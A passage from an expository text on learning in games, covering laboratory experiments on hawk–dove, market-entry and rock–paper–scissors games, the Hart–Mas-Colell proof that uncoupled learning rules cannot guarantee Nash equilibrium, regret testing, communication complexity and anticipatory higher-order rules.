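The gap shrinks when κ is below 1/2 and grows when κ is above 1/2, but the groups separate completely only if κ is above 2/3. Once one group is all hawks and the other all doves, a dove faces hawks with weight κ, and staying a dove is the best reply only above that threshold. Between 1/2 and 2/3, replicator dynamics lead to a state in which one group is all hawks and the other is mixed. With κ = 0.6, one-sixth of the mixed group are hawks.

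Benndorf and colleagues tested this with 144 subjects in six sessions, each with two groups of twelve, using the payoffs from Oprea and colleagues. Each session ran six values of κ for 210 seconds each, in varying order. The table compares the predicted gap between the groups' shares of hawks with the observed gap in the last minute.

| Weight on the other group, κ | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
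|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.15 in three sessions; 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions; 0.45 in one |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The change occurs roughly where the theory predicts, but more gradually than predicted. At κ = 0.6 the gap should grow at only a fifth of its rate at κ = 1, so some of those sessions may have ended before it became large.

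When κ was 1, the hawkish group had more than 99 per cent hawks in five of the six sessions, but several of the dovish groups still had almost 20 per cent hawks. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some members of a dovish group resist the low payoff and try to push play towards the other equilibrium. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk–dove game*, attribute part of the discrepancy to noise. Random errors pull any share towards one half, so they lower the share of hawks in the mixed state and make the separation less extreme. Both effects appear in the data. Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq, in *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, conclude that making one population stronger from the start can make coordination easier, partly because the weaker population then loses less from miscoordination.

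In a wider test, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) ran 48 variants of coupled games and found that behaviour also largely followed the replicator predictions, with some systematic deviations. Subjects in these experiments could see what each action would currently pay, so the results do not show whether people who see only a few past encounters would settle in the mixed states that Arigapudi and colleagues describe.

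### Sorting into roles

When a group of twelve has two-thirds hawks, everyone may be mixing with probability 2/3, or eight people may always play hawk and four always dove. Oprea and colleagues found that many subjects specialised, even in the one-population periods. Gradient play predicts that they should. Suppose that each of n players responds to the average deviation of the other n − 1:

dyᵢ/dt = −k·(average deviation of the others).

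Adding up all n equations shows that the group's average deviation shrinks at rate k. Any two players face the same opponents except for each other, so subtracting their equations shows that the difference between them grows at rate k/(n − 1). The group's average therefore returns to equilibrium n − 1 times as fast as the individuals move apart. With two players the rates are equal, as in the market game, but with twelve the average returns eleven times as fast as the players move apart. An observer who looks only at the average will see rapid convergence to the mixed equilibrium while the individual players slowly leave it.

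The incentive to sort was also weak in the one-population periods, because hawks and doves soon earned almost the same. Only about 60 per cent of subjects were playing the better action at any moment. With two populations, the payoff difference widened as the groups separated, and about 80 per cent played the better action.

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, studied whether players sort themselves into those who enter a market and those who stay out. Six players each decide whether to enter. Staying out pays 8 dollars, and entering pays 8 + 2(2.1 − m) dollars, where m is the number of entrants. In a pure equilibrium, two players enter and earn 8.20 dollars each, while the other four stay out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22. Duffy and Hopkins prove that every mixed equilibrium of such a game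 is a saddle point under replicator dynamics, and that players who favour actions in proportion to what those actions have earned them almost surely end up at a pure equilibrium.

Earlier experiments had produced about the equilibrium number of entrants, but individual behaviour had matched no equilibrium. One experiment lasted only 20 rounds, and others kept changing the size of the market. Duffy and Hopkins had nine groups of six play the same game for 100 rounds. In three groups, players saw only their own payoffs and did not know that they were playing with other people. In another three, players knew the payoff formula and learned the number of entrants after each round. In the last three, they also saw what each of the other players had done.

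Two of the three groups that saw individual choices reached a pure equilibrium and kept to it until the end, one from round 54 and the other from round 85. The third held one for only seven rounds. The other six groups moved toward a pure equilibrium but did not settle at one. Duffy and Hopkins measured how unequally the players shared the entries, on a scale where 0 means everyone enters equally often and 0.67 means the same two always enter. In the last ten rounds the average was 0.65 for the groups that saw individual choices, 0.62 for those that saw only their own payoffs and 0.50 for those that saw the number of entrants.

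Over the last 50 rounds, two groups had nearly the same average number of entrants but different patterns of entry. In the group that saw individual choices, the average was 2.00, and the same two players accounted for nearly all the entries. In the group that saw only totals, the average was 2.04, and four players each entered about half the time.

Neither of the learning models Duffy and Hopkins consider can explain why seeing individual choices sped up the sorting, since a player's best reply depends only on how many others enter. Players may have used their visible choices to claim a role. In one group, three players competed for the two places, and their average payoff fell to $6.20 before one of them gave up, but Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case of this.

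Chmura, Güth and colleagues (2010), in *The Minority of Three-Game*, asked people directly for their mixed strategies. In this game, three players choose X or Y, and a player who is alone on one side earns 1 while the others earn 0. Each player wants to differ from both of the others, whereas in Jordan's game each wants to differ from only one. The game has pure equilibria, but in each of them two players earn 0 and would still earn 0 if either one switched sides. In the only symmetric equilibrium, every player chooses X or Y with equal probability.

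The experiment had 108 subjects, who played 50 rounds, each with a partner newly drawn from a pool of nine. Each round, every subject filled a virtual urn with 100 balls labelled X or Y, and the computer drew one ball to decide the subject's action. Subjects therefore didn't have to produce random sequences themselves, which people find difficult.

According to *The Minority of Three-Game*, the average urn held 49.2 X balls out of 100, and the average payoff was 0.254, compared with 0.25 at the symmetric equilibrium. Individual subjects were much further from equilibrium. Only about a quarter chose as if tossing a fair coin. One subject put in 50 balls of each kind every round, while another regularly alternated between 100 X balls and none. Learning from one's own past payoffs best described about a third of subjects, and rules based on beliefs about opponents fit poorly.

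By the formula above, the average in a pool of nine returns to 1/2 eight times as fast as individuals move apart. Gradual learning would therefore produce an average close to 1/2 and large differences between individuals after 50 rounds. But the same pattern would appear if people who are indifferent between two actions followed different habits.

### Averages that hide a cycle

Averages can also hide changes over time. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) note in *Testing the TASP* that Brown and Rosenthal reanalysed an earlier experiment in 1990 and found that action frequencies approached equilibrium while successive choices remained correlated. Cason and colleagues therefore designed a game in which cycling would change the average.

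One laboratory game adds a fourth action, called Dumb, to rock–paper–scissors, so it is not an anti-coordination game. Dumb earns 90 against each of the other actions and 0 against itself. In one version, a win with rock, paper or scissors pays 150 and a draw between them pays 60. In the other, a win pays 120 and a draw pays 90. Both versions have the same unique equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time. Under fictitious play with fading memory, players approach this equilibrium in the first version, but in the second they approach a cycle of rock, paper and scissors without Dumb.

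The experiment had 144 subjects in groups of twelve, who played 80 rounds with random partners. Each group played one version of the game. Half the groups played for stakes 2.5 times as high, which should make people respond more sharply and so move further from the unstable equilibrium. The table shows how often subjects chose Dumb.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable version | 42% | 38% |
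| Unstable version | 37% | 26% |

The lowest figure occurs where learning theory predicts it, but it is well above zero and close to the 25 per cent that random choice among four actions would give. Noise alone does not explain the table, because a model of equilibrium with random errors predicts the same frequencies in both versions and play closer to equilibrium at higher stakes. Still, the evidence for instability is modest. The effect of stakes in the unstable version only just reaches the 5 per cent level of significance, and subjects chose Dumb more often over time in every condition. Cason and colleagues estimated subjects' sensitivity to payoffs at between 0.01 and 0.07, but learning should move away from the equilibrium of the unstable version only when sensitivity is above about 0.17.

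Cycles were much easier to see in the continuous-time experiment in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2012). Eleven groups of eight played versions of rock–paper–scissors, without the fourth action, in three-minute periods. The equilibrium probabilities were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in all versions, so that equilibrium play would look different from choosing uniformly at random. Subjects clicked on a triangle to choose any mixture of the three actions, and its colours showed which mixtures currently paid best. In one condition, a subject's mixture moved gradually towards the chosen point, taking ten seconds to move from one corner to another.

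In that condition, the group's average mixture circled the equilibrium about ten times in a typical period. The direction reversed, as predicted, when the experimenters reversed the order of which action beat which. Random errors would not produce a consistent direction. The cycles were larger in the unstable versions but persisted in the stable one, where the theory predicts that they die out. Averaged over time, play was still fairly close to equilibrium. When the same games ran in separate nine-second rounds, cycles were weak or absent, so the usual laboratory format can hide or suppress them.

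### Jordan's game

In the equilibrium of Jordan's game, each player chooses as if by tossing a coin, and theories of learning differ on whether players will reach it. The equilibrium is unstable under naive Bayesian learning, in which players treat their opponents as if they followed fixed mixtures. Under sophisticated Bayesian learning, players have beliefs about one another's payoffs, play the equilibrium those beliefs imply, and revise the beliefs after watching what the others do. Mukherji and Runkle (2000) note in *Learning to Be Unpredictable* that this process always converges to Nash equilibrium but requires players to process a great deal of information.

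Jordan's game is well suited to testing the second theory because a player can see every action without knowing who wants to match or avoid whom. In two-player matching pennies, by contrast, one player wins what the other loses, so players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's.

The experimenters' conclusions changed. In 1994, Mukherji and colleagues reported that average play was consistent with the equilibrium when subjects could see everyone's actions, even if they did not know everyone's payoffs, but inconsistent with it when they had incomplete information about both. In *An experimental study of information and mixed-strategy play*, Mukherji, McCabe and Runkle (2000) could not reject the equilibrium when subjects had full information about actions and payoffs, but did reject it when subjects lacked full payoff information. Mukherji and Runkle conclude that subjects did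 not learn one another's payoffs by watching them play, which sophisticated Bayesian learning requires them to do.

This finding is also a problem for uncoupled rules, because subjects who followed such rules would behave the same whether or not they knew one another's payoffs. Fully informed subjects may have reasoned about the game instead of only adjusting to what happened.

Average play could be near 1/2 even if the players were not at the equilibrium. If each player best-replies to the rival's previous choice, they follow the six-step cycle unless all three start in the same market, and each spends half of the rounds in North. Other features of the data would distinguish this cycle from equilibrium play.

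| | Mixed equilibrium | Best replies to the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's share of rounds in North | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of rounds with all three in one market | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average total payoff | 1.5 | 2 |
| Chance that a player repeats the last choice | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In the 1994 study, Mukherji and colleagues went beyond averages and developed tests for the independence of choices that the mixed equilibrium implies. A clean six-step cycle would fail these tests, but a weaker tendency to cycle could pass them. For example, if a player avoids the rival's last choice 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, a test at the 5 per cent level with 100 rounds of data would fail to detect this about five times out of six.

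Equilibrium play in this game is also compatible with noisy learning, since a little noise is enough to hold players near the mixed equilibrium of the ring. The uneven version that Kleinberg and colleagues analysed would give a sharper test. With M = 7, each player shows heads one-eighth of the time at the equilibrium, but half the time in a six-step cycle with steps of equal length. Noise would also raise the share of heads, but the total payoff could distinguish it from cycling, since the total would be 8 in the cycle and 6 if all three players tossed fair coins.

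## The theorem that uncoupled learning cannot guarantee Nash equilibrium

In laboratory experiments, play in Jordan's game was closer to the mixed equilibrium when subjects knew one another's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no rule in a large class of learning rules guarantees that players without this knowledge will reach Nash equilibrium. The proof uses only Jordan's game and games very close to it.

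### What an uncoupled rule may use

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's change of strategy depends only on the players' current strategies and the player's own payoff function. In symbols,

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x lists everyone's strategies and uᵢ is player i's payoff function. The player may use the whole payoff table, not just what each action currently earns, so the definition covers many more rules than gradient play and its relatives. Hart and Mas-Colell defend it by remarking that what other players do is much easier to observe than why they do it.

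The proof relies on one consequence of the definition. If a player has the same payoff function in two games, and the players' current strategies are also the same, the player must move in the same way in both.

Uncoupled rules may even move players towards worse actions. Earlier proofs of non-convergence, starting with Shapley's in 1964, dealt with rules under which players roughly improve their payoffs, such as fictitious play, best replies and replicator dynamics, all of which are uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that failures to converge need not come from how players respond to payoffs, since not knowing the other players' payoffs is enough to cause them.

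The theorem concerns families of games that each have a single equilibrium. A successful rule must be smooth, rest at the equilibrium and converge to it from every starting point. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium must also have negative real parts, so that play nearby converges exponentially fast. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule meets these conditions throughout a family that contains every game with payoffs within some fixed distance of those of Jordan's game, however small that distance is.

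### The proof

Take Jordan's three firms, and let firm i earn aᵢ instead of 1 when it is in North and its rival is in South. The numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all close to 1, and the other payoffs stay the same. Firm 1 is indifferent between the markets when a₁(1 − x₂) = x₂, which gives x₂ = a₁/(a₁ + 1). The same calculation for the other firms gives the equilibrium

xᵢ = aᵢ₋₁/(aᵢ₋₁ + 1),

where firm 3 counts as the firm before firm 1. This is the only equilibrium, because the best replies to pure strategies are the same as in Jordan's game. As in the market game, a firm's own payoffs do not affect its equilibrium probability.

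If only firm 3's payoff changes, to a₃ = y/(1 − y), the equilibrium moves to (y, 1/2, 1/2). With a₃ at about 1.04, for example, firm 1's equilibrium probability is 0.51. A rule that converges to equilibrium in this game must be at rest there, so firm 1's probability must not change at (0.51, 1/2, 1/2).

In Jordan's game, where a₃ is 1, the same point is not an equilibrium, because firm 3 expects 0.49 in North and 0.51 in South. Firm 1 should move back to 1/2, but an uncoupled rule can use only the firm's own payoff function and the current strategies. Both are the same in the two games, so firm 1 must stand still in Jordan's game too.

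The same argument applies to every y near 1/2. In Jordan's game, firm 1's speed therefore stays zero when only x₁ varies, so the derivative of its speed with respect to its own probability is zero. That derivative is the first diagonal entry of the matrix A in the linear approximation dy/dt = Ay. Changing a₁ instead moves only firm 2's equilibrium probability, and changing a₂ moves only firm 3's, so the other two diagonal entries are also zero. The trace is then zero, as it is under replicator dynamics, so the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts, contrary to what the rule was supposed to achieve.

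More of the matrix follows in the same way. If a₂ and a₃ both change, the equilibrium becomes (x₁, 1/2, x₃) for any x₁ and x₃ near 1/2, and firm 1's payoffs are still unchanged. Firm 1 must therefore stand still whenever firm 2 is at 1/2. To a first approximation, it can respond only to firm 2, and the linear system must be

dy₁/dt = c·y₂, dy₂/dt = d·y₃, dy₃/dt = e·y₁

for some numbers c, d and e. This is the ring system from before, with eigenvalues λ³ = cde. Uncoupled rules in this class can differ only in the couplings, and unless one of these is zero, some eigenvalue has a positive real part. For example, suppose that each firm chases its rival instead of avoiding it, so that the couplings are all +1. Differences between the firms now die out, but their common lean, which shrank under gradient play, grows at rate 1.

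Smooth fictitious play is uncoupled, and enough noise makes the equilibrium of Jordan's game stable under it. This is consistent with the theorem because the rule's resting point moves off the equilibrium when payoffs are uneven. In the neighbouring game with a₃ = 1.04, firm 1 sees no payoff gap at the equilibrium (0.51, 1/2, 1/2), so it moves back towards 1/2 at a rate of 0.01, and the firms settle somewhere else.

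### What the ring supplies

Each game in the family has a single equilibrium, so the failure cannot come from players aiming at different ones. In the ring, each player's equilibrium probability changes with a separate payoff parameter that belongs to another player. The ring also has an odd number of dimensions, which makes play move away from the equilibrium instead of circling it.

The argument needs an odd number of eigenvalues. In matching pennies, the diagonal entries are also zero, but the two eigenvalues can be ±i, and play can circle near the equilibrium, as it does under gradient play. With three firms, at least one eigenvalue is real, because complex eigenvalues come in pairs with equal real parts. The three real parts sum to zero, so if none were positive, all would be zero and the real eigenvalue would be 0. Therefore, if 0 is not an eigenvalue, some eigenvalue has a positive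 real part.

Hart and Mas-Colell remark that the details of the example matter very little. The trace is also zero at the completely mixed equilibrium of any other game, if the rule must work throughout a suitable family of games around that game.

Their other example has two players and shows that randomising is not essential. Each player chooses a point in a disk and, near the centre, wants to be exactly twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. Further out, the target also rotates around the centre, so the centre is the only equilibrium. (On a line segment there would have to be others.) Both players have a unique best reply everywhere and never need to randomise. A player who is already best-replying must stand still, because the other player's payoffs might make the current point an equilibrium. One uncoupled rule with this property moves each player straight towards their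 best reply:

dx₁/dt = 2x₂ − x₁, dx₂/dt = 2x₁ − x₂.

Under this rule, any displacement the players share grows at rate 1. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that every uncoupled rule that meets their conditions near this game has an eigenvalue with positive real part at the centre.

The players' information would be enough to recognise an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell cite Aumann and Brandenburger's result that rational players are in Nash equilibrium if each knows their own payoffs and everyone's strategies. An uncoupled rule uses exactly this information, but the theorem shows that it does not guarantee that players will reach an equilibrium.

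### Testing the premises

**The rule must work for a whole neighbourhood of games.** In Jordan's game alone, the uncoupled rule dxᵢ/dt = 1/2 − xᵢ reaches the equilibrium from every starting point. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all between 0.96 and 1.04, the rule stops within about 0.01 of each firm's equilibrium probability, and no firm could gain more than about 0.01 by changing strategy. Within a small neighbourhood, the theorem therefore rules out exact convergence but not a good approximation. In the uneven version of Kleinberg and colleagues, with its payoff of 7, players show heads one-eighth of the time in equilibrium, so the same rule would be far off.

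The three payoffs must also be able to vary independently. If the firms knew that a₁, a₂ and a₃ were equal, each could work out the equilibrium from its own payoffs and move straight to it. Uncoupled rules converge in some special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where, as Hart and Mas-Colell point out, a player can infer the opponent's payoffs from its own.

In the ring, an uncoupled rule can avoid an eigenvalue with a positive real part only if cde = 0, meaning that at least one firm does not respond to its rival to a first approximation. All the eigenvalues are then zero, and the linear approximation does not determine whether play returns slowly to equilibrium or drifts away. The proof excludes such rules by assuming that convergence is exponential.

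A weaker requirement is that play stay near the equilibrium without having to converge to it. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) studies which equilibria uncoupled rules can learn in this sense, and connects the answer to whether the players could all do better by moving together. It gives two examples, each with two players and two actions. In the first, both players could gain by a joint move, and play leaves the mixed equilibrium. In the second, no joint move benefits both, and play stays near it. The market game resembles the first example, and matching pennies the second.

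**The state consists only of the current strategies.** The proof puts firm 1 at the same point in two games and concludes that it must move the same way in both. If firm 1 also kept a record of how play reached that point, the record and firm 1's response could differ between the games. Toonsi and Shamma show that rules with extra internal variables can reach some mixed equilibria that standard-order rules move away from.

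**The rule is smooth and deterministic.** The proof differentiates the rule, so it does not cover rules that jump, such as exact best replies. It also does not cover rules that involve chance. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) extends the ring construction to games in which strategies are quantum states. It describes the obstacles in the classical literature as informational, and memory and randomness as the ways to overcome them. It also lists a result by Milionis and co-authors that does not depend on uncoupledness. They found games in which every learning dynamic fails to reach equilibrium from some starting points.

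### Searching at random

In Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 paper, players meet in rounds, see everyone's past actions and know only their own payoffs. If they may act at random, they could search by trying strategies until they reach an equilibrium and then stopping. But no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because that requires knowing whether the others could gain by switching strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell worked out how much of the past players must recall for such a search to succeed.

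Suppose first that players recall only the last round. Each player repeats their action if it was a best reply and otherwise chooses at random. In a two-player game where every action has a single best reply, this rule reaches a pure equilibrium if there is one. In the market game, two firms that collide each toss a coin, so they separate with probability 1/2 per round and then stay apart.

With three players this can fail. The counterexample adds a third market, West, to Jordan's game. If all three firms are in West, each earns 6, and this is the only pure equilibrium. If two are in West, all three earn 0. If only one is in West, it earns 1, while the other two earn 3 each if they are in different markets and 2 each if they share one. If none are in West, the firms play Jordan's game for a payoff of 4.

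If the firms start split between North and South, exactly one of them wants to move. The other two are best-replying and must stay, because they don't know the others' payoffs and the current play might be an equilibrium. If the dissatisfied firm goes to North or South, the firms are still split between those two markets. If it goes to West, the other two are still best-replying, so only the firm in West can move next. West therefore never has more than one firm, and the firms never reach the equilibrium there. The frequencies of play cannot approach a mixed equilibrium either, because the firms never all meet in North or in South, as they sometimes would under either of the game's two mixed equilibria.

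Recalling one more round is enough. Under the new rule, a player repeats an action only if all players made the same choices in both of the last two rounds and the action was a best reply. Otherwise the player chooses at random. A repeated round now signals all players to check whether their own action was a best reply. In the game with West, the firms stay at West once they all happen to choose it twice in a row, which would take about 750 rounds on average if they kept choosing at random until then. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that play under this rule reaches a pure equilibrium, with probability 1, in every game that has one.

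In Jordan's game, play under the same rule never settles. In the long run, all three firms toss coins in 84 per cent of rounds, and in the rest two firms repeat their last choice while the third tosses a coin. This is close to equilibrium play, but only because each firm tosses a fair coin in the equilibrium of Jordan's game. In the uneven version, the best replies to pure actions are the same, so the firms would still play heads about half the time.

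### Finding a mixed equilibrium by search

To find mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell have players act at random until the last 2K rounds consist of the same block of K rounds played twice. Each player then checks whether the frequencies of their own actions in the block are approximately a best reply to the others' frequencies. If every player's are, they all repeat the block for ever. The long-run frequencies of each player's actions therefore settle at an approximate equilibrium in every game, including the ring.

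However, firms can match the frequencies of an equilibrium without earning its payoffs. Suppose that in every block of two rounds, the three firms all choose North and then all choose South. Each firm spends half its time in each market, which is a best reply to rivals who do the same, so every firm is satisfied and the pattern continues. Every firm earns 0 in every round, but would earn 1/2 in the equilibrium with the same frequencies.

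Hart and Mas-Colell fix this with random delays, in which a player occasionally repeats the previous action once before continuing the pattern. Since the players do this independently, their patterns shift relative to one another, and every combination of actions occurs about as often as it would in equilibrium. In the ring, each firm then earns about 1/2 on average.

The players' intentions in each round still do not converge, and Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no rule based on the last R rounds can make them converge in every game. The argument resembles the one from 2003, and Jordan's game illustrates it. If the firms' intentions converged to the equilibrium, every possible sequence of R rounds would eventually occur, including R rounds with firm 1 in North and the other two in South. Firm 1 would still have to toss a nearly fair coin after that sequence. Now suppose that firms 2 and 3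 earn more in South whatever anyone else does. In the only equilibrium, firm 1 is in North and the others are in South, so after the same sequence firm 1 would have to choose North almost for certain. Firm 1 has the same payoffs and remembers the same rounds in both games, so no single rule can meet both requirements.

Uncoupled learning can bring players' mixed strategies to an approximate equilibrium in every game with bounded payoffs if each player has a finite memory and can decide what to keep in it. In Hart and Mas-Colell's last construction, a dissatisfied player breaks a repeated block by choosing a different action. If the repetition continues for one more round, everyone must be satisfied. The players then stop updating their memories, and each plays the mixture given by the action frequencies in the remembered block. In the ring, each firm ends up at a mixture close to 1/2.

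In games with several equilibria, such a search favors some over others, because random play is much more likely to produce an even mixture of actions than the same action every round. In the market game, there are 63,504 ways for both firms to spend exactly five of ten rounds in North, but only one way to follow each pure equilibrium for all ten. A search over blocks is therefore much more likely to stop near the mixed equilibrium than at either pure one. The firms earn less at the mixed equilibrium, and payoff-seeking rules lead to the pure ones.

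Players also ignore payoffs when choosing what to try next in the search. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that even the mild requirement that players never choose the currently worst action would prevent convergence. In Jordan's game each player has two actions, so this requirement forces everyone to best-reply, and play cycles.

### Regret testing

Players in these searches watch one another's actions. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, describe a rule for players who see only their own payoffs and need not know that they have an opponent. They present it as a story about a person with hats full of tickets:

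1. A day consists of a large number of rounds. In each round the player draws a ticket from the current hat, takes the action written on it and puts the ticket back. A hat with six tickets for North and four for South stands for the mixture 0.6.
2. Phone calls interrupt the player at random in a small fraction of rounds. During a call the player absent-mindedly picks any action with equal probability.
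3. At the end of the day, the player compares the average payoff from rounds without a call with the average payoff that each action earned during calls.
4. If some action did better during calls by more than a set tolerance, the player takes a new hat at random, and every hat has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

The calls are experiments to estimate how much better a player would have done with a different action. On most days a satisfied player changes nothing, which gives the other player time to learn.

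Matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium, shows how the search works. Suppose the matcher's hat gives heads with probability 0.5 and the mismatcher's gives heads with probability 0.6. The matcher earns 0.6 from heads during calls, compared with 0.5 on average, and so takes a new hat. The mismatcher is indifferent and keeps the old one, even though it is the unbalanced hat. But the matcher's new hat will probably be unbalanced too, which gives the mismatcher a reason to change. If both are dissatisfied on the same day, they may both pick hats near 0.5, and then neither sees a reason to change again.

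Neither player knows when they have reached an equilibrium, and an unlucky day can still make one of them leave it. Foster and Young therefore compare the time it takes to find an equilibrium with the time spent there. Near an equilibrium, the chance that a player leaves at the end of a day shrinks exponentially with the length of the day, while the chance of finding an equilibrium does not. With long enough days and small enough tolerances, the players' behaviour in any two-player game is an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, with probability at least 1 − ε at any sufficiently late time. If the players tighten the settings slowly enough over time, their behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria. A player with two actions needs to keep only seven numbers in memory.

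The 2003 theorem does not apply to the rule because a player's hat depends on earlier random draws. For the same reason, the current hat is not a function of the last R rounds, so the result on recall does not apply either.

Foster and Young's guarantee can require very long days. With payoffs between 0 and 1, two actions each and ε = 0.1, their formulas give hats with about 54,000 tickets and days of about 7 × 10¹⁷ rounds. At a billion rounds a second, one day would last about 21 years. These values are sufficient for the proof, but much shorter days may work in practice.

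Foster and Young left open whether the method works in every game with three or more players, so their theorem does not cover the ring. Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, extended the result to almost all games with any number of players. Their condition is roughly that the equations defining each equilibrium can be inverted, which is true in Jordan's game. In their version, players occasionally take a new mixture even when they are satisfied, and the settings tighten over time. The players' mixed strategies then converge to a single Nash equilibrium with probability 1. The players do not need to see one another's actions, but they must coordinate enough to use the same settings and change strategies at the same times.

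Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proves that when players see only their own payoffs, no rule makes play converge to pure equilibria, with probability 1, in almost all games that have them. As Hart and Mas-Colell had suggested, such players have to keep experimenting even when they appear to be at an equilibrium, since they can learn whether another action has become better only by trying it. Babichenko also constructs a rule that converges to approximate equilibria. Only this second result is relevant to the ring, which has no pure equilibrium.

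### How long it takes

All these methods search over combinations of actions or strategies, so the time they need grows exponentially with the number of players. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, prove that no uncoupled procedure can avoid this exponential growth. They count the bits of information that players have to exchange before they can identify an equilibrium. Players communicate through their actions, so n players with two actions each can exchange at most n bits per round.

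For pure equilibria, the proof shows that finding one can require as much communication as checking whether two private sets overlap. It splits the players into two teams and gives each team a private set of joint actions. When the players' joint action is in a team's set, every member of that team gets a payoff of 2. Otherwise, two members of the team play matching pennies, so one of them can always gain by switching actions. A pure equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the two sets share a joint action. There are 2ⁿ joint actions, and in the worst case two parties who each know one set must exchange 2ⁿ bits to find out whether the sets overlap. Each round of play conveys n bits, so the players need at least 2ⁿ/n rounds, which is about 36 million for thirty players.

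Hart and Mansour also prove exponential lower bounds for mixed equilibria, and for pure equilibria in games where players who change strategies one at a time, each improving their own payoff, must eventually reach a pure equilibrium. The full version, *How Long to Equilibrium?*, contains the same bounds.

The bounds apply to the hardest games of a given size, which do not include rings. In a general two-action game with n players, each player's payoff table has 2ⁿ entries, while in a ring it has only four. Players who knew they were in a ring like Jordan's could use the first few rounds to encode their payoffs in binary, playing North for 0 and South for 1, and then compute the equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell warn that this kind of signalling effectively voids the assumption of uncoupledness, which is one reason they study rules that do not depend on the date.

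The number of rounds regret testing needs also depends on the accuracy required. Germano and Lugosi estimate that the number needed to come within ε of equilibrium grows like a power of 1/ε, with an exponent at least proportional to the total number of actions of all players. Greater accuracy can therefore take far longer to reach, even in a three-player ring.

### Why correlated equilibrium is easier

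Some uncoupled rules do reach correlated equilibria, in which players respond to private signals that may be related to one another, without blind search. In one such rule, regret matching, a player calculates after each round how much more they would have earned on average had they played a different action every time they played their latest one. The larger this regret, the more likely they are to switch to that different action, though they usually stay with their current one. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that if everyone follows this rule, the long-run frequencies of joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria in every game.

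The difference comes from how the two kinds of equilibrium are defined. Joint play is a correlated equilibrium if no player would have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. Each player can check this condition from their own payoffs and correct any violation. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to act independently, which no player can ensure alone. Hart and Mansour add a mathematical reason, which is that correlated equilibria solve a finite list of linear inequalities, while a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of a nonlinear function. They show that players can find a correlated equilibrium with an amount of communication that grows only polynomially with the number of players, even though the payoff tables are just as large.

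In Jordan's game, the six-step cycle gives a correlated equilibrium if the firms spend equal time at each step. When firm 1 is in North, firm 2 is in South two-thirds of the time, so firm 1 would do worse by switching to South. The same is true of every other firm and market. Each firm earns 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 at the Nash equilibrium. The pattern is not a Nash equilibrium because the firms' choices are strongly related.

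Convergence to correlated equilibrium is also weaker. It concerns the frequencies of play, not what the players intend in a given round, and these frequencies may keep moving within the set of correlated equilibria without settling at one point. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly proposed a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium concept or in the way players reach it.

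## What memory adds to learning rules

In the proof of the 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell, firm 1 must not change its strategy at (0.51, 1/2, 1/2) because it cannot tell Jordan's game from the neighbouring game whose equilibrium is at that point. If play continues, firm 1's payoffs stay constant in the neighbouring game, where nobody moves, but soon change in Jordan's game. There, firm 3 starts to shift towards South, firm 2 then shifts towards North, and firm 1's payoff in North begins to fall. A firm that remembers its recent payoffs can notice this change and respond to it.

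### Responding to a forecast

A *higher-order rule* gives each player extra variables, z, which change with the player's payoffs. The player follows an ordinary rule such as gradient play, but responds to p + φ instead of the payoff vector p, where φ is a correction that depends on p and z:

dx/dt = f(x, p + φ(p, z)), dz/dt = g(p, z).

Toonsi and Shamma require that, for any constant payoffs, z has a resting value at which the correction is zero, so Nash equilibria that were resting points of the ordinary rule remain resting points. The modified rule is still uncoupled, since each player uses only their own payoffs.

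In the *anticipatory rule*, z tracks the payoffs with a delay:

dz/dt = λ(p − z), and the player responds to p + γλ(p − z).

Suppose the payoff in North has been rising at 0.1 per unit of time and λ = 5. Then z stays 0.02 below the payoff, so λ(p − z) is 0.1, the rate at which the payoff is rising. The player responds to p + 0.1γ, the payoff North will have γ units of time from now if the trend continues. The number γ sets how far ahead the player looks, and λ sets how quickly the estimate of the trend adjusts. When payoffs stop changing, z catches up with them and the correction γλ(p − z) shrinks to zero.

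Toonsi and Shamma point out a connection to the "optimistic" rules, which give extra weight to the latest observation. If time moves in steps of length 1/λ and γ is also 1/λ, the player responds to the latest payoff plus its change since the previous step, so a payoff that rose from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as 0.7.

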